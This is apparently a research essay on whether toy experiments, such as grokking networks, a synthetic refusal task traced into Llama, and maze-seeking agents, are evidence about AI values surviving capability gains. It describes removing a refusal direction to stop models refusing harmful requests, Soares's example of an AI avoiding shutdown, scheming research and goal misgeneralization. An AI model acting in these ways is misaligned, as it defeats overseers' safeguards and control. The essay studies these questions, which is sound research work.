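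These predictions depend on how efficiently the network can store a rule, how easily it can learn the rule and whether training still rewards it, not on what the rule is for. If each output is a separate symbol, the meaning of "no answer" cannot affect the result. Suppose a researcher renames that output "purple" and requires the network to output "purple" whenever a question contains one of the ten numbers. The training calculations stay the same, so the "purple" rule and the refusal rule will survive grokking equally often.

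## Whether a rule's survival is evidence about values

A "purple" rule should survive grokking as often as a refusal rule does, but nobody would take its survival as good news about an AI's values. Anyone who draws that conclusion from a refusal rule needs an argument that connects the rule to values. It would have three premises:

1. The output rule shares with values the features that determine how they generalize.
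2. Grokking is like a sudden gain in capability.
3. Whatever preserves or erases the rule would do the same to values.

If all three hold, whether the rule survives is evidence about whether values survive, though the evidence is weaker if the three hold only roughly.

### What psychologists ask of a test

Psychologists often study attributes they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, so they have to show that their tests measure these attributes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to do this. It calls such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct.

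In their main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs only this correlation. But if the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. The test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

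The two explanations predict different correlations. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends (0.45 in the example) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking (0.55). If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate with career aims, and in the example they hardly do. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. They argue that researchers who cannot name predictions that might fail have only rationalized their interpretation of the test.

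A measure does not have to look like the thing it measures. A column of mercury does not look hot, but its height agrees with our sense of heat, gives nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and fits a theory of why heat makes mercury expand. So it matters little that a refusal rule looks nothing like honesty. The more serious problem is that researchers have not built a comparable network of predictions around the rule.

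Suppose a rule's survival through grokking measures how well trained properties withstand gains in capability. This would imply at least two predictions:

- Changes to training that help the rule survive should also help a language model stay honest as it becomes more capable.
- Rules that are more like values should survive more or less often than arbitrary rules that are equally easy to learn and store.

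Checking the first prediction requires running the grokking experiment. The second would help rule out the rival explanation that a rule's survival depends on how much storage it needs, much as career aims helped to rule out ambition. So far, the "purple" rule supports this rival explanation, because its name suggests no value. Values in large AI systems might also depend on how much storage they need, but someone would have to show that.

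Cronbach and Meehl conclude that an intelligence test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their schoolwork. If coaching improves both, the test may still be a good measure. Freezing a language model's input vectors would be like coaching that raises only test scores if it preserved the model's refusals but did nothing for its honesty.

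People who disagree about a construct may also disagree about what counts as evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same results can convince one and not the other. The two sides of the debate about the sharp left turn have a similar disagreement. Millidge is encouraged that AI systems learn human judgements easily, while Soares says in advance that skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way. Soares could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. That makes it hard to design an experiment whose result both sides would accept.

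Alignment research shares this problem with psychology. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

Better tests are possible, even for questions without a right answer. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six language models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at different levels of tax. Whatever clean rivers are worth, support should fall as the tax rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. The two newest models passed every such test that the researchers could score. Alexander and Kling admit that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, without weighing anything, but the weaker models' failures show that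 models don't pass automatically. The rule "prefer even" has nothing comparable to the tax, because no feature of an addition question should make the preference stronger or weaker.

### Apes, desserts and the word "refuse"

The vocabulary of these experiments can make the first premise look better supported than it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticizes similar language in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language.

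The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which looked like a new phrase. Later the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Terrace also considered whether the apes made signs almost at random until they got what they wanted. Nim's best-known "sentence" was a series of 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange.

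Summerfield and colleagues find the same readiness to attribute human traits in some work on language models. For example, one paper found that models could tell transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts, and concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. By that reasoning, a network that distinguishes indoor from outdoor photographs would know whether its own computer was indoors. Summerfield and colleagues accept that words for mental states are sometimes reasonable, but want the evidence to support what the words imply. "Deception", for example, implies that a system gives false information while keeping an accurate representation of the truth.

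Calling the output a "refusal" implies that the network has an answer to withhold, which it lacks unless it learned the sums first. Even then, a researcher would want to find signs of 14, the correct answer modulo 97, inside the network while it gives "no answer" to 50 + 61. Without such evidence, a neutral name such as "output 97" describes the behaviour just as well. Readers would also be much less tempted to draw conclusions about values from "the network still gives output 97 for 1,840 pairs" than from "the network kept its refusals".

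Changing the story around an experiment can also show how much the result depends on that story. In some scheming experiments, a model has to finish a set of problems and also shut itself down, and it sometimes fails to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is similarly inconsistent when it has to recommend dessert A but is told that dessert B is better. If it is, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the behaviour. Renaming "no answer" as "purple" is a test of this kind for arithmetic networks.

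This critique does not show that AI systems cannot scheme, and it treats the risk as serious. It also concedes that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI capabilities are growing fast. That difference matters for language models, which have become far more capable since 2025, but it has little bearing on a network that can only ever add.

### Grokking as a gain in capability

The second premise is only partly true. Performance on new questions rises suddenly both in grokking and in the change Soares describes, but grokking extends one skill to the rest of one table, while Soares has in mind an AI that masters whole fields without specific training in their hardest tasks. The causes may also differ. Weight decay, which drives grokking in many experiments, can also remove a list of exceptions, whereas a language model that improves because it has more data or computing power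 might gain as much ability without a similar removal. A small network could therefore lose its rule for a reason unrelated to becoming more capable.

### From rats to people

The third premise raises a problem familiar from medicine. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Before concluding anything about humans, they had to know whether humans resemble rats or mice in this respect. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this case in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

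One approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is reason to doubt it. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know. A more careful researcher would check that the same mechanism operates in both species, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example in which X causes Z and Z causes Y in the model. To confirm that the target works the same way, we have to learn that both links hold there. But then we already know that X causes Y in the target, and the model is redundant.

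In the grokking experiment, X could be a sudden gain in capability, Z could be a change in which mechanisms take the least capacity to store, and Y could be the loss of a trained property. A researcher who had confirmed every link of this chain in a large AI would no longer need the adding network.

Steel's proposed solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the model and the target only at the stages where important differences are likely. Comparing late stages is especially useful if every earlier difference would show up there. For example, the body breaks down aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans, but the second makes the poison harmless very effectively in mice and not in rats or humans. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were a better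 model for humans than mice, without deliberately exposing anyone to the poison.

If a small network loses its rule because a more efficient general mechanism replaces a memorized one, alignment researchers could similarly look for that replacement in language models during ordinary training. This approach has some precedent, since researchers have found the mechanism behind one toy model's refusal rule in language models too.

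However, the aflatoxin researchers had the advantage of studying something that had already happened. People had eaten contaminated food and developed cancer, and the question was whether aflatoxins were the cause. Khosrowi distinguishes this from predicting the effect of something that has not happened yet, where the later stages of the process cannot yet be examined. He argues that comparative process tracing is unlikely to help with such predictions if researchers rely on the numerical data that economists usually prefer, and suggests that they may need qualitative evidence. The sharp left turn is a prediction of this kind. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls process tracing the best analysis so far but suggests that some extrapolations may work without it.

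Khosrowi also distinguishes three ways in which a model and its target can differ, and each has a counterpart here:

- **The amount of some relevant factor.** A language model may have far more spare capacity than a small network, so storing exceptions may cost it relatively little.
- **The strength of a factor's effect.** The same increase in weight decay might erase a rule in one network and hardly affect another.
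- **The causal structure.** A pathway that leads to the loss of a property may exist in only one of the two.

The most serious difference seems to be structural. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, as practice for letting people switch it off. The training fails once the AI becomes capable enough, because its new capability gives it a reason to avoid removal. The adding network has no such mechanism. Even if it were a perfect model of how storage requirements affect trained properties, its rule could survive every time while a large AI lost the corresponding value.

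Mechanisms do not always carry over even between similar language models, but some models do appear to share one. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares three such models and finds that training shifted their internal activity in nearly the same direction. An index of this similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind, which suggests a shared mechanism.

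But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a contrary result from two copies of one language model, one trained on insecure computer code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's "misalignment direction" from its activity reduced its misbehaviour, but removing the direction found in the code model increased it. The directions were similar among models trained on advice or general chat, but quite different in models trained on code. If the format of the training data can matter this much within a single base model, we should not assume that an adding network and a language model lose properties for the same reason.

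### What a toy can still do

Defenders of toy experiments can accept these points and still defend them well. A model organism needs to share only the mechanism under study. Rats differ from people in countless ways, but for aflatoxins, mainly the relevant steps of metabolism mattered. Similarly, a network without values may be perfectly adequate for studying whether training removes exceptions that take a lot of capacity to store.

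AI researchers use "model organism" for a model they deliberately train to show unwanted behaviour. The essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues for building them and describes several degrees of realism. In the least realistic experiments, researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. In the most realistic experiments, the behaviour appears even though the developers trained against it. An output rule that a researcher writes into the labels is among the least realistic cases. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay doubts that early experiments are strong evidence about AI outside the lab, but thinks they are a reasonable way to begin.

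Toy experiments can also refute universal claims. Doshi and colleagues found networks that learned to add but kept their memorized wrong answers. Even one such network, however small, refutes the claim that networks always lose any property their new capability does not need. Other networks lost those answers under stronger weight decay, which refutes the claim that trained properties always survive grokking.

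Philosophers disagree about how much this achieves. Some hold that a very simple model can teach us about the world by changing our confidence in claims that something is necessary or impossible. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) argues that we learn nothing about a real-world target from such a model unless we add information or assumptions about the target. That objection doesn't seem to apply to a claim about all networks, since the adding network is one of them. But Soares's claim covers only AI systems that generalize far beyond their training, so no adding network can be a counterexample to it. Because training kept rewarding the wrong answers, they also don't refute the stricter claim that all networks lose any property that neither their capability nor their training requires.

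Researchers also use toy setups to test measuring tools. Because they know which rule they trained into a network, they can check whether a tool finds it. This works less well than one might hope. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

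They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. They also trained 96 more models, mostly on text written by the first group. For those that learned from trained models, the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%, although these models showed the quirks about as often as their teachers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the family of models they checked, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between training methods.

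*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) suggests that damage from training may be part of why a model's hidden rule is hard to detect. Wang and colleagues studied 80 released models that each used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. They retrained each model on the same rule with a gentler method. In models that recovered more of their general knowledge and chat ability, the rule also tended to show up more clearly through the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model organism's general abilities as well as its target behaviour. They also recommend removing the trigger from the input to see whether the behaviour stops. For an adding network, that means checking that it answers questions that contain no forbidden numbers.

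If the same outward behaviour can be easy or hard to detect depending on how a model learned it, one success on an adding network is weak evidence that a tool is reliable elsewhere. Researchers should at least try the tool on networks that learned the same rule in different ways, such as some trained on it from the start and others that learned to add first. A failure is more informative, because a known rule in a tiny network should be easy to detect.

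Finally, toy networks can serve as a baseline for what happens without values because they are so simple. Suppose a language model keeps refusing dangerous requests after a jump in capability. If a network with no values also keeps refusing under similar conditions, then persistence alone does not support the conclusion that the language model values safety. The toy would give researchers a more mundane explanation to consider, as Terrace did in the study of apes.

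### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how much a rule's survival should change someone's mind. Let V be the claim that values would survive a sudden gain in capability, and let E be the result that the output rule survives grokking. Then

P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) / [P(E | V) × P(V) + P(E | not V) × P(not V)],

where P(E | V) is the probability that the rule survives if values would survive, and P(E | not V) is the probability that it survives if they would not.

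Suppose a researcher starts out 50% confident in V. If the rule has a 90% chance of surviving whether or not V is true, its survival leaves the researcher's confidence at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%. If the chance is 90% when V is true and 60% when V is false, survival raises confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. In that second case, failure would change the researcher's confidence more than survival would. The rule has a 10% chance of failing if V is true and a 40% chance if V is false, so failure would lower confidence to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

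Doubts about whether the network shares a mechanism with large AI systems make the rule's chance of surviving depend less on whether values would survive. Suppose the researcher gives a shared mechanism a 20% chance. With a shared mechanism, the rule has a 95% chance of surviving if values would survive and a 20% chance if they would not. Without one, it has a 90% chance either way. The rule's overall chance of surviving is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 91% if values would survive and 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 76% if they would not.

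| Chance that the rule survives if values would | Chance that it survives if values would not | Confidence after survival | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 91% | 76% | 54% | 27% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show why repeating the experiment adds limited evidence about values. Ten surviving networks are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because all ten runs depend on the same uncertain link between the rule and values. Treating them as independent, at 90% and 60%, would wrongly raise a researcher's confidence from 50% to 98%. Repetition shows how reliably the rule survives in such networks, but if their behaviour is irrelevant to values, further survivals are irrelevant too.

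### Experiments that could go either way

The two chances can differ only if the experiment's outcome is uncertain and depends on something that also affects values. The simplest design, in which every label follows "prefer even", doesn't meet these conditions. The renaming argument predicts that the rule will do exactly as well as ordinary addition, whether Soares or Millidge is right about large AI systems.

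The design that first trains the network on the even answer and later accepts either one is better because it leaves open whether the rule survives. AI developers face a related question when they train a model to be honest and then train it further on tasks where honesty doesn't affect the reward. The experiment would be still more informative if the network wrote its answers digit by digit, because a preference for even last digits could then survive as one general tendency and not only as 97 separate choices.

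A researcher could also design a task in which following the rule hurts performance once the network becomes more capable. Suppose the network can turn the 97-position dial from earlier only forwards, by 1, 5 or 20 positions at a time, and must reach its target in as few turns as possible. The output rule is never to stop at position 50 on the way. In training, the rule would only decide between equally short routes. To get from 45 to 70, for example, the network can turn the dial by 5 and then 20, which stops at 50, or by 20 and then 5, which doesn't. The labels would always show the second route.

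After the network has learned to find short routes in general, the researcher would test it on journeys such as 30 to 70. Two turns of 20 would complete this journey but stop at 50, while the shortest route that avoids 50 takes five turns. The training data fit both "always avoid 50" and "avoid 50 when doing so adds no turns", so they don't determine which rule the network will follow. In this test, the network's new skill can conflict with its old restriction, which is closer to what Soares describes than anything in the addition task.

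None of these designs alone can establish how far apart the two chances are. To estimate the gap, researchers could make the same changes to training in small networks and in language models, such as stronger weight decay or an earlier end to the labels that show the rule. They could then rank the changes by how well they preserve the output rule, and again by how well they preserve, for example, a language model's honesty. If the two rankings largely agreed, a rule's survival would deserve more weight as evidence about values. If they did not, it would be sensible to start by setting both chances at 90%.

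## A toy refusal rule whose mechanism was also found in language models

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studies what changes inside a language model when developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers built an artificial version of the problem, studied the mechanism of a refusal rule in a small network, and then found that mechanism in Meta's Llama models too. This is probably the strongest case for using an output rule as a stand-in for values, goals or preferences.

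### "Design a bomb" in an invented language

"Design a bomb" is a dangerous request, but "design a bicycle" and "tell me the history of bombs" are not. The danger comes from the combination of a task and its object. Jain and colleagues reproduced this with meaningless symbols:

1. Twelve symbols, called operators, stand for tasks such as "design". Each operator replaces every symbol in a string with another one, and never gives two different symbols the same replacement. An input contains two operators, which the network has to apply one after the other.
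2. A string of 15 to 25 symbols, called the operand, stands for an object such as "bomb". A program generates it from a grammar, whose rules expand one starting symbol into several, then each of those into several more, like the branches of a tree.
3. The researchers divided the branches into two groups and used ten of the operators. Two operators are unsafe with every string, two are safe with every string, and the other six are safe with strings from one group and unsafe with strings from the other. An input is unsafe if both its operators are unsafe for its string.
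4. For an unsafe input, the required output is a "null" symbol in every position.

The network had about three million weights. It learned the grammar and the operators over 100,000 training steps, then learned the refusals over 10,000 steps of safety fine-tuning. It could therefore already carry out the unsafe tasks when it learned to refuse them.

Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. The simplest trains the network to imitate the required outputs. The other two, unlearning and direct preference optimization, also train it away from the outputs it should avoid. With every method, the network got at least 98.6% of the output symbols right for safe inputs and at least 99.6% for unsafe ones.

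### What the fine-tuning changed

Safety fine-tuning made a small adjustment that changes how the network processes unsafe inputs but barely affects safe ones. This adjustment pushes the network's activity for unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights could not produce, so the two kinds of input form separate clusters.

The adjustment is easiest to see in a single layer, which multiplies a list of activations **a** by a matrix of weights W. If fine-tuning changes the weights from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output changes by

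ΔW**a** = Σ σᵢ (**v**ᵢ · **a**) **u**ᵢ.

Each **v**ᵢ is a direction that the change responds to, **u**ᵢ is the direction in which it shifts the output, and σᵢ is the strength of that shift. The change does not affect activations at right angles to every **v**ᵢ.

Jain and colleagues found that the strongest **v**ᵢ lined up with the activations for unsafe inputs, while the effect on safe inputs was close to zero. The **u**ᵢ lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the original W could produce. (Their abstract describes this as the weights' "null space", which usually means the inputs that a matrix ignores. The measurements concern the left null space, which contains directions at right angles to all the matrix's possible outputs.)

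The second finding means little without a comparison, because even a random direction would lie mostly outside the range of the original weights. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so those weights can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a random direction would score about √(3/4), or 0.87, on a scale where 1 means entirely outside. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a control network to keep following instructions as usual, and its changes stayed closer to the original range. Safety fine-tuning therefore seems to have a distinctive effect.

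To measure the clusters, they took each input's distance from the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance from the average safe one. In the deeper layers, the result was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, as expected. Unsafe inputs also came to vary mainly along a single direction, which accounted for 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

They then tested whether the weight change causes the separation by adding ΔW to the original weights in varying amounts, from none to 1.5 times the full change. The clusters moved further apart as the amount grew.

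### The same tests on Llama

Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short instructions and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. They kept 100 of these for evaluation. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the pretrained versions, which had been trained only to predict text.

| Finding in the small network | Result in Llama |
|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters | Found in both chat models |
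| The weight change pushes outputs outside their old range | Found in Llama-2, but without a control model |
| The weight change acts mainly on unsafe inputs | Indirect support: in Llama-2, activations for unsafe inputs moved further outside their old range |
| Adding more of the weight change separates the clusters further | Found in Llama-2 |

The results are qualitatively similar, but the evidence from Llama is weaker. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so some of the differences may come from learning to follow instructions. The second row is particularly hard to interpret without a control model, because Llama-2 7B expands 4,096 numbers to 11,008 in the corresponding layers, and a random change would therefore score about 0.79.

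The instructions were also easier to tell apart than the artificial inputs. The small network had to combine a task with its object to identify an unsafe input. Llama could have identified most of the published unsafe examples from the verb alone, including hijacking airplanes, stealing money and poisoning the environment, although "design a bomb" also requires the object.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, present evidence that safety is not neatly separate from everything else in language models. In five models, including Llama-2 7B, they identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the improvement in mathematics than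 keeping the part along random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also shared many of their main directions, sometimes more than activations for two sets of harmful prompts did.

This is consistent with the existence of clusters, because two clusters can vary along the same directions while their averages are far apart. But it counts against describing the whole weight change in Llama as a safety mechanism. The evidence that the toy model's clusters also appear in Llama is stronger than the evidence that its specialized weight change does.

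### Why this toy was a good choice

Refusal in a chat model is itself partly an output rule, because chat models answer many different dangerous requests with a few stock phrases, such as "I can't assist with that". The null symbol imitates this narrow range of outputs, so the toy rule shares the feature under study with real refusal. This gave Jain and colleagues an advantage over anyone who uses a refusal rule to study honesty.

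More recent work supports the comparison but complicates it. Researchers found in 2024 that they could largely stop a model from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from its activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these categories differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet adding any of them to the activations had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information.

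In that respect, refusal works like a single control. But when Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the time in categories such as incomplete requests. A single null symbol represents the shared control but not the different reasons for refusing.

Jain and colleagues also made a claim modest enough to check. They inferred from the small network that safety training would produce certain clusters and weight changes in Llama, not that Llama had good values. Anyone with access to Llama's weights could look for those clusters and changes. This comparison is an example of comparative process tracing, and it was possible because refusal-trained models already existed.

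The toy rule fits some newer models less well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that penalizes unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help. OpenAI used it in GPT-5 in place of a binary judgement about the user's intent. A model trained this way may give a general explanation but leave out dangerous details, and the toy's null symbol cannot represent such a partial answer. Trading safety against helpfulness is also closer than the toy rule to the weighing of standards that values involve.

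### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

A language model can represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse, whereas a person who refuses to help build a bomb usually does so because they think bombs are harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares a model's activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the fixed symbols that follow it and mark the start of the model's turn. At the end of the request, the activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, even if the model goes on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the fixed symbols, they cluster by whether the model refuses.

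The researchers then added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after harmless requests. When they pushed the activations in the harmfulness direction, the model's answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse when the question isn't added.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, got mixed results from a similar test. Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in a Qwen model. In a Llama model it initially reversed 23%, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with a random one.

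Experiments that remove weights also support the separation. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 weights, choosing those that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones. The models became much worse at producing harmful content but could still recognize harmful requests, explain the danger and refuse. These four abilities depended on largely different sets of weights.

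Reblitz-Richardson also traced when the two abilities develop in OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish snapshots from its training. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text were nearly in their final form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction mostly formed after pretraining, and its cosine similarity to its closest forerunner in the pretrained model was only 0.155. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but lowered accuracy on moral judgements only from 75% to 73%.

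To see what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements, and swapped parts of the model's activations between the two. Swapping more of the moral directions had an increasing effect on the model's judgement but not on its refusals:

| Moral directions swapped | Share of full effect on judgement | Share of full effect on refusal |
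|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model can tell about right and wrong. With so few pairs, however, the uncertainty range for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. How separate refusal is from judgement also seems to vary between models. In Llama-3.1, swapping the moral directions produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, and removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%.

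Refusal also seems to be distinct from a model's general character. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that in one Llama and one Qwen model, the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the default assistant persona, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06.

The small network cannot reproduce any of these separations, because "unsafe" and "answer with null" always occur together in its training. A combination is unsafe only because the researchers decided that the network should refuse it. The Llama clusters could likewise reflect harm, refusal or both, since the chat models presumably refused most of the unsafe instructions. Jain and colleagues did not see the clusters in pretrained Llama-2. If Llama learns moral distinctions as early as OLMo does, the clusters probably reflect refusal more than harm.

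A researcher could add an operator for labelling a combination safe or unsafe without carrying it out. If the network still gave the same labels with ΔW removed, it would have a judgement of safety separate from its refusals. It still wouldn't have anything like concern about harm, because no outcome in the task is better or worse for anyone.

### Adding a jump in capability

The study also lacks the sudden gain in capability that the grokking experiment needs. The network had learned its tasks before safety fine-tuning began, and Jain and colleagues report that the weight change developed slowly over the next 10,000 steps. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful abilities became separable from useful ones gradually over the stages of OLMo-3's training. Neither study tested what happens to existing refusals when a model becomes more capable.

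Jain and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this. Ten operators form 100 ordered pairs, and a researcher could leave some pairs out of training. The network would learn the refusals while it could handle only the pairs it had practised, then continue training until it could also combine operators it had never seen together. Some of these new combinations would be unsafe, and the researcher could check whether the network refused them. If the network learned to combine operators gradually, the experiment would test a gain in capability but not a sudden one.

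## Toy agents that seek objects in a maze

Agents that learn by trial and error get much less guidance than a network whose labels specify an output rule, because several goals may earn the same reward throughout training. Researchers can tell which goal an agent has learned only by changing its surroundings so that the goals lead to different behavior. These small experiments still take fairly little compute, and they are closer stand-ins for goals and preferences than modular arithmetic is.

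### A coin that always lay at the end

In the classic example, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun kept running to the right-hand end of the level after the coin had moved. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the end of the level, so "get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "move right" all earned the same reward. To separate the last two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the end wall".

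Even this description fits only part of the agent. One component of the network chose the moves, and another estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest beside the end wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. The agent therefore ran past the spot where its own estimates were highest, and a researcher would reach different conclusions about what it valued depending on which component they examined.

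In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

The agent ignored the coin much less often when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such levels matter. They define a proxy goal as one that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but not in some new ones. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy there at the expense of the intended goal.

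Suppose the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce one that always pursues the proxy. The wrong goal can therefore survive training, but whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

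Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best achievable. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so those levels become common in training. In their experiments with small mazes, this method prevented goal misgeneralization more often than training on randomly drawn levels, though not always. It also requires the reward to be correct in those unusual levels.

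### Choosing between two objects

The CoinRun researchers had a particular wrong goal in mind. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked the more open question of what an agent will pursue if its training never made it choose.

Brown and Young trained agents in random 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The objects were black, red or blue crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of these 12 agents further, each to reach one of the eight red or black objects. That produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

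In the tests, the maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To see whether the choices formed a ranking, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that chess players use for ratings. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

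1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 191 points, for example, means a 75% chance of being picked. These scores require more than transitivity. If an agent picks A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, it should pick A over C nine times out of ten.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for an average of 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average covers a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

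The result is notable because the original 108 agents never had to choose between objects during training, let alone received a reward for ranking them consistently. It is also much closer to a preference in the ordinary sense than "prefer even" is, because each object appears in 23 pairs, giving an agent many chances to make the intransitive choices that the arithmetic task rules out.

However, the ranking may only show that a network reacts more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others. That would also make its choices consistent, just as a moth might reliably fly to the brighter of two lamps. On average, objects also scored lower than the outcome of reaching nothing, so part of the ranking concerns objects that an agent seldom pursued.

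### What the first goal leaves behind

Agents trained in two stages were still influenced by their earlier goal. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. After both stages, it favoured blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

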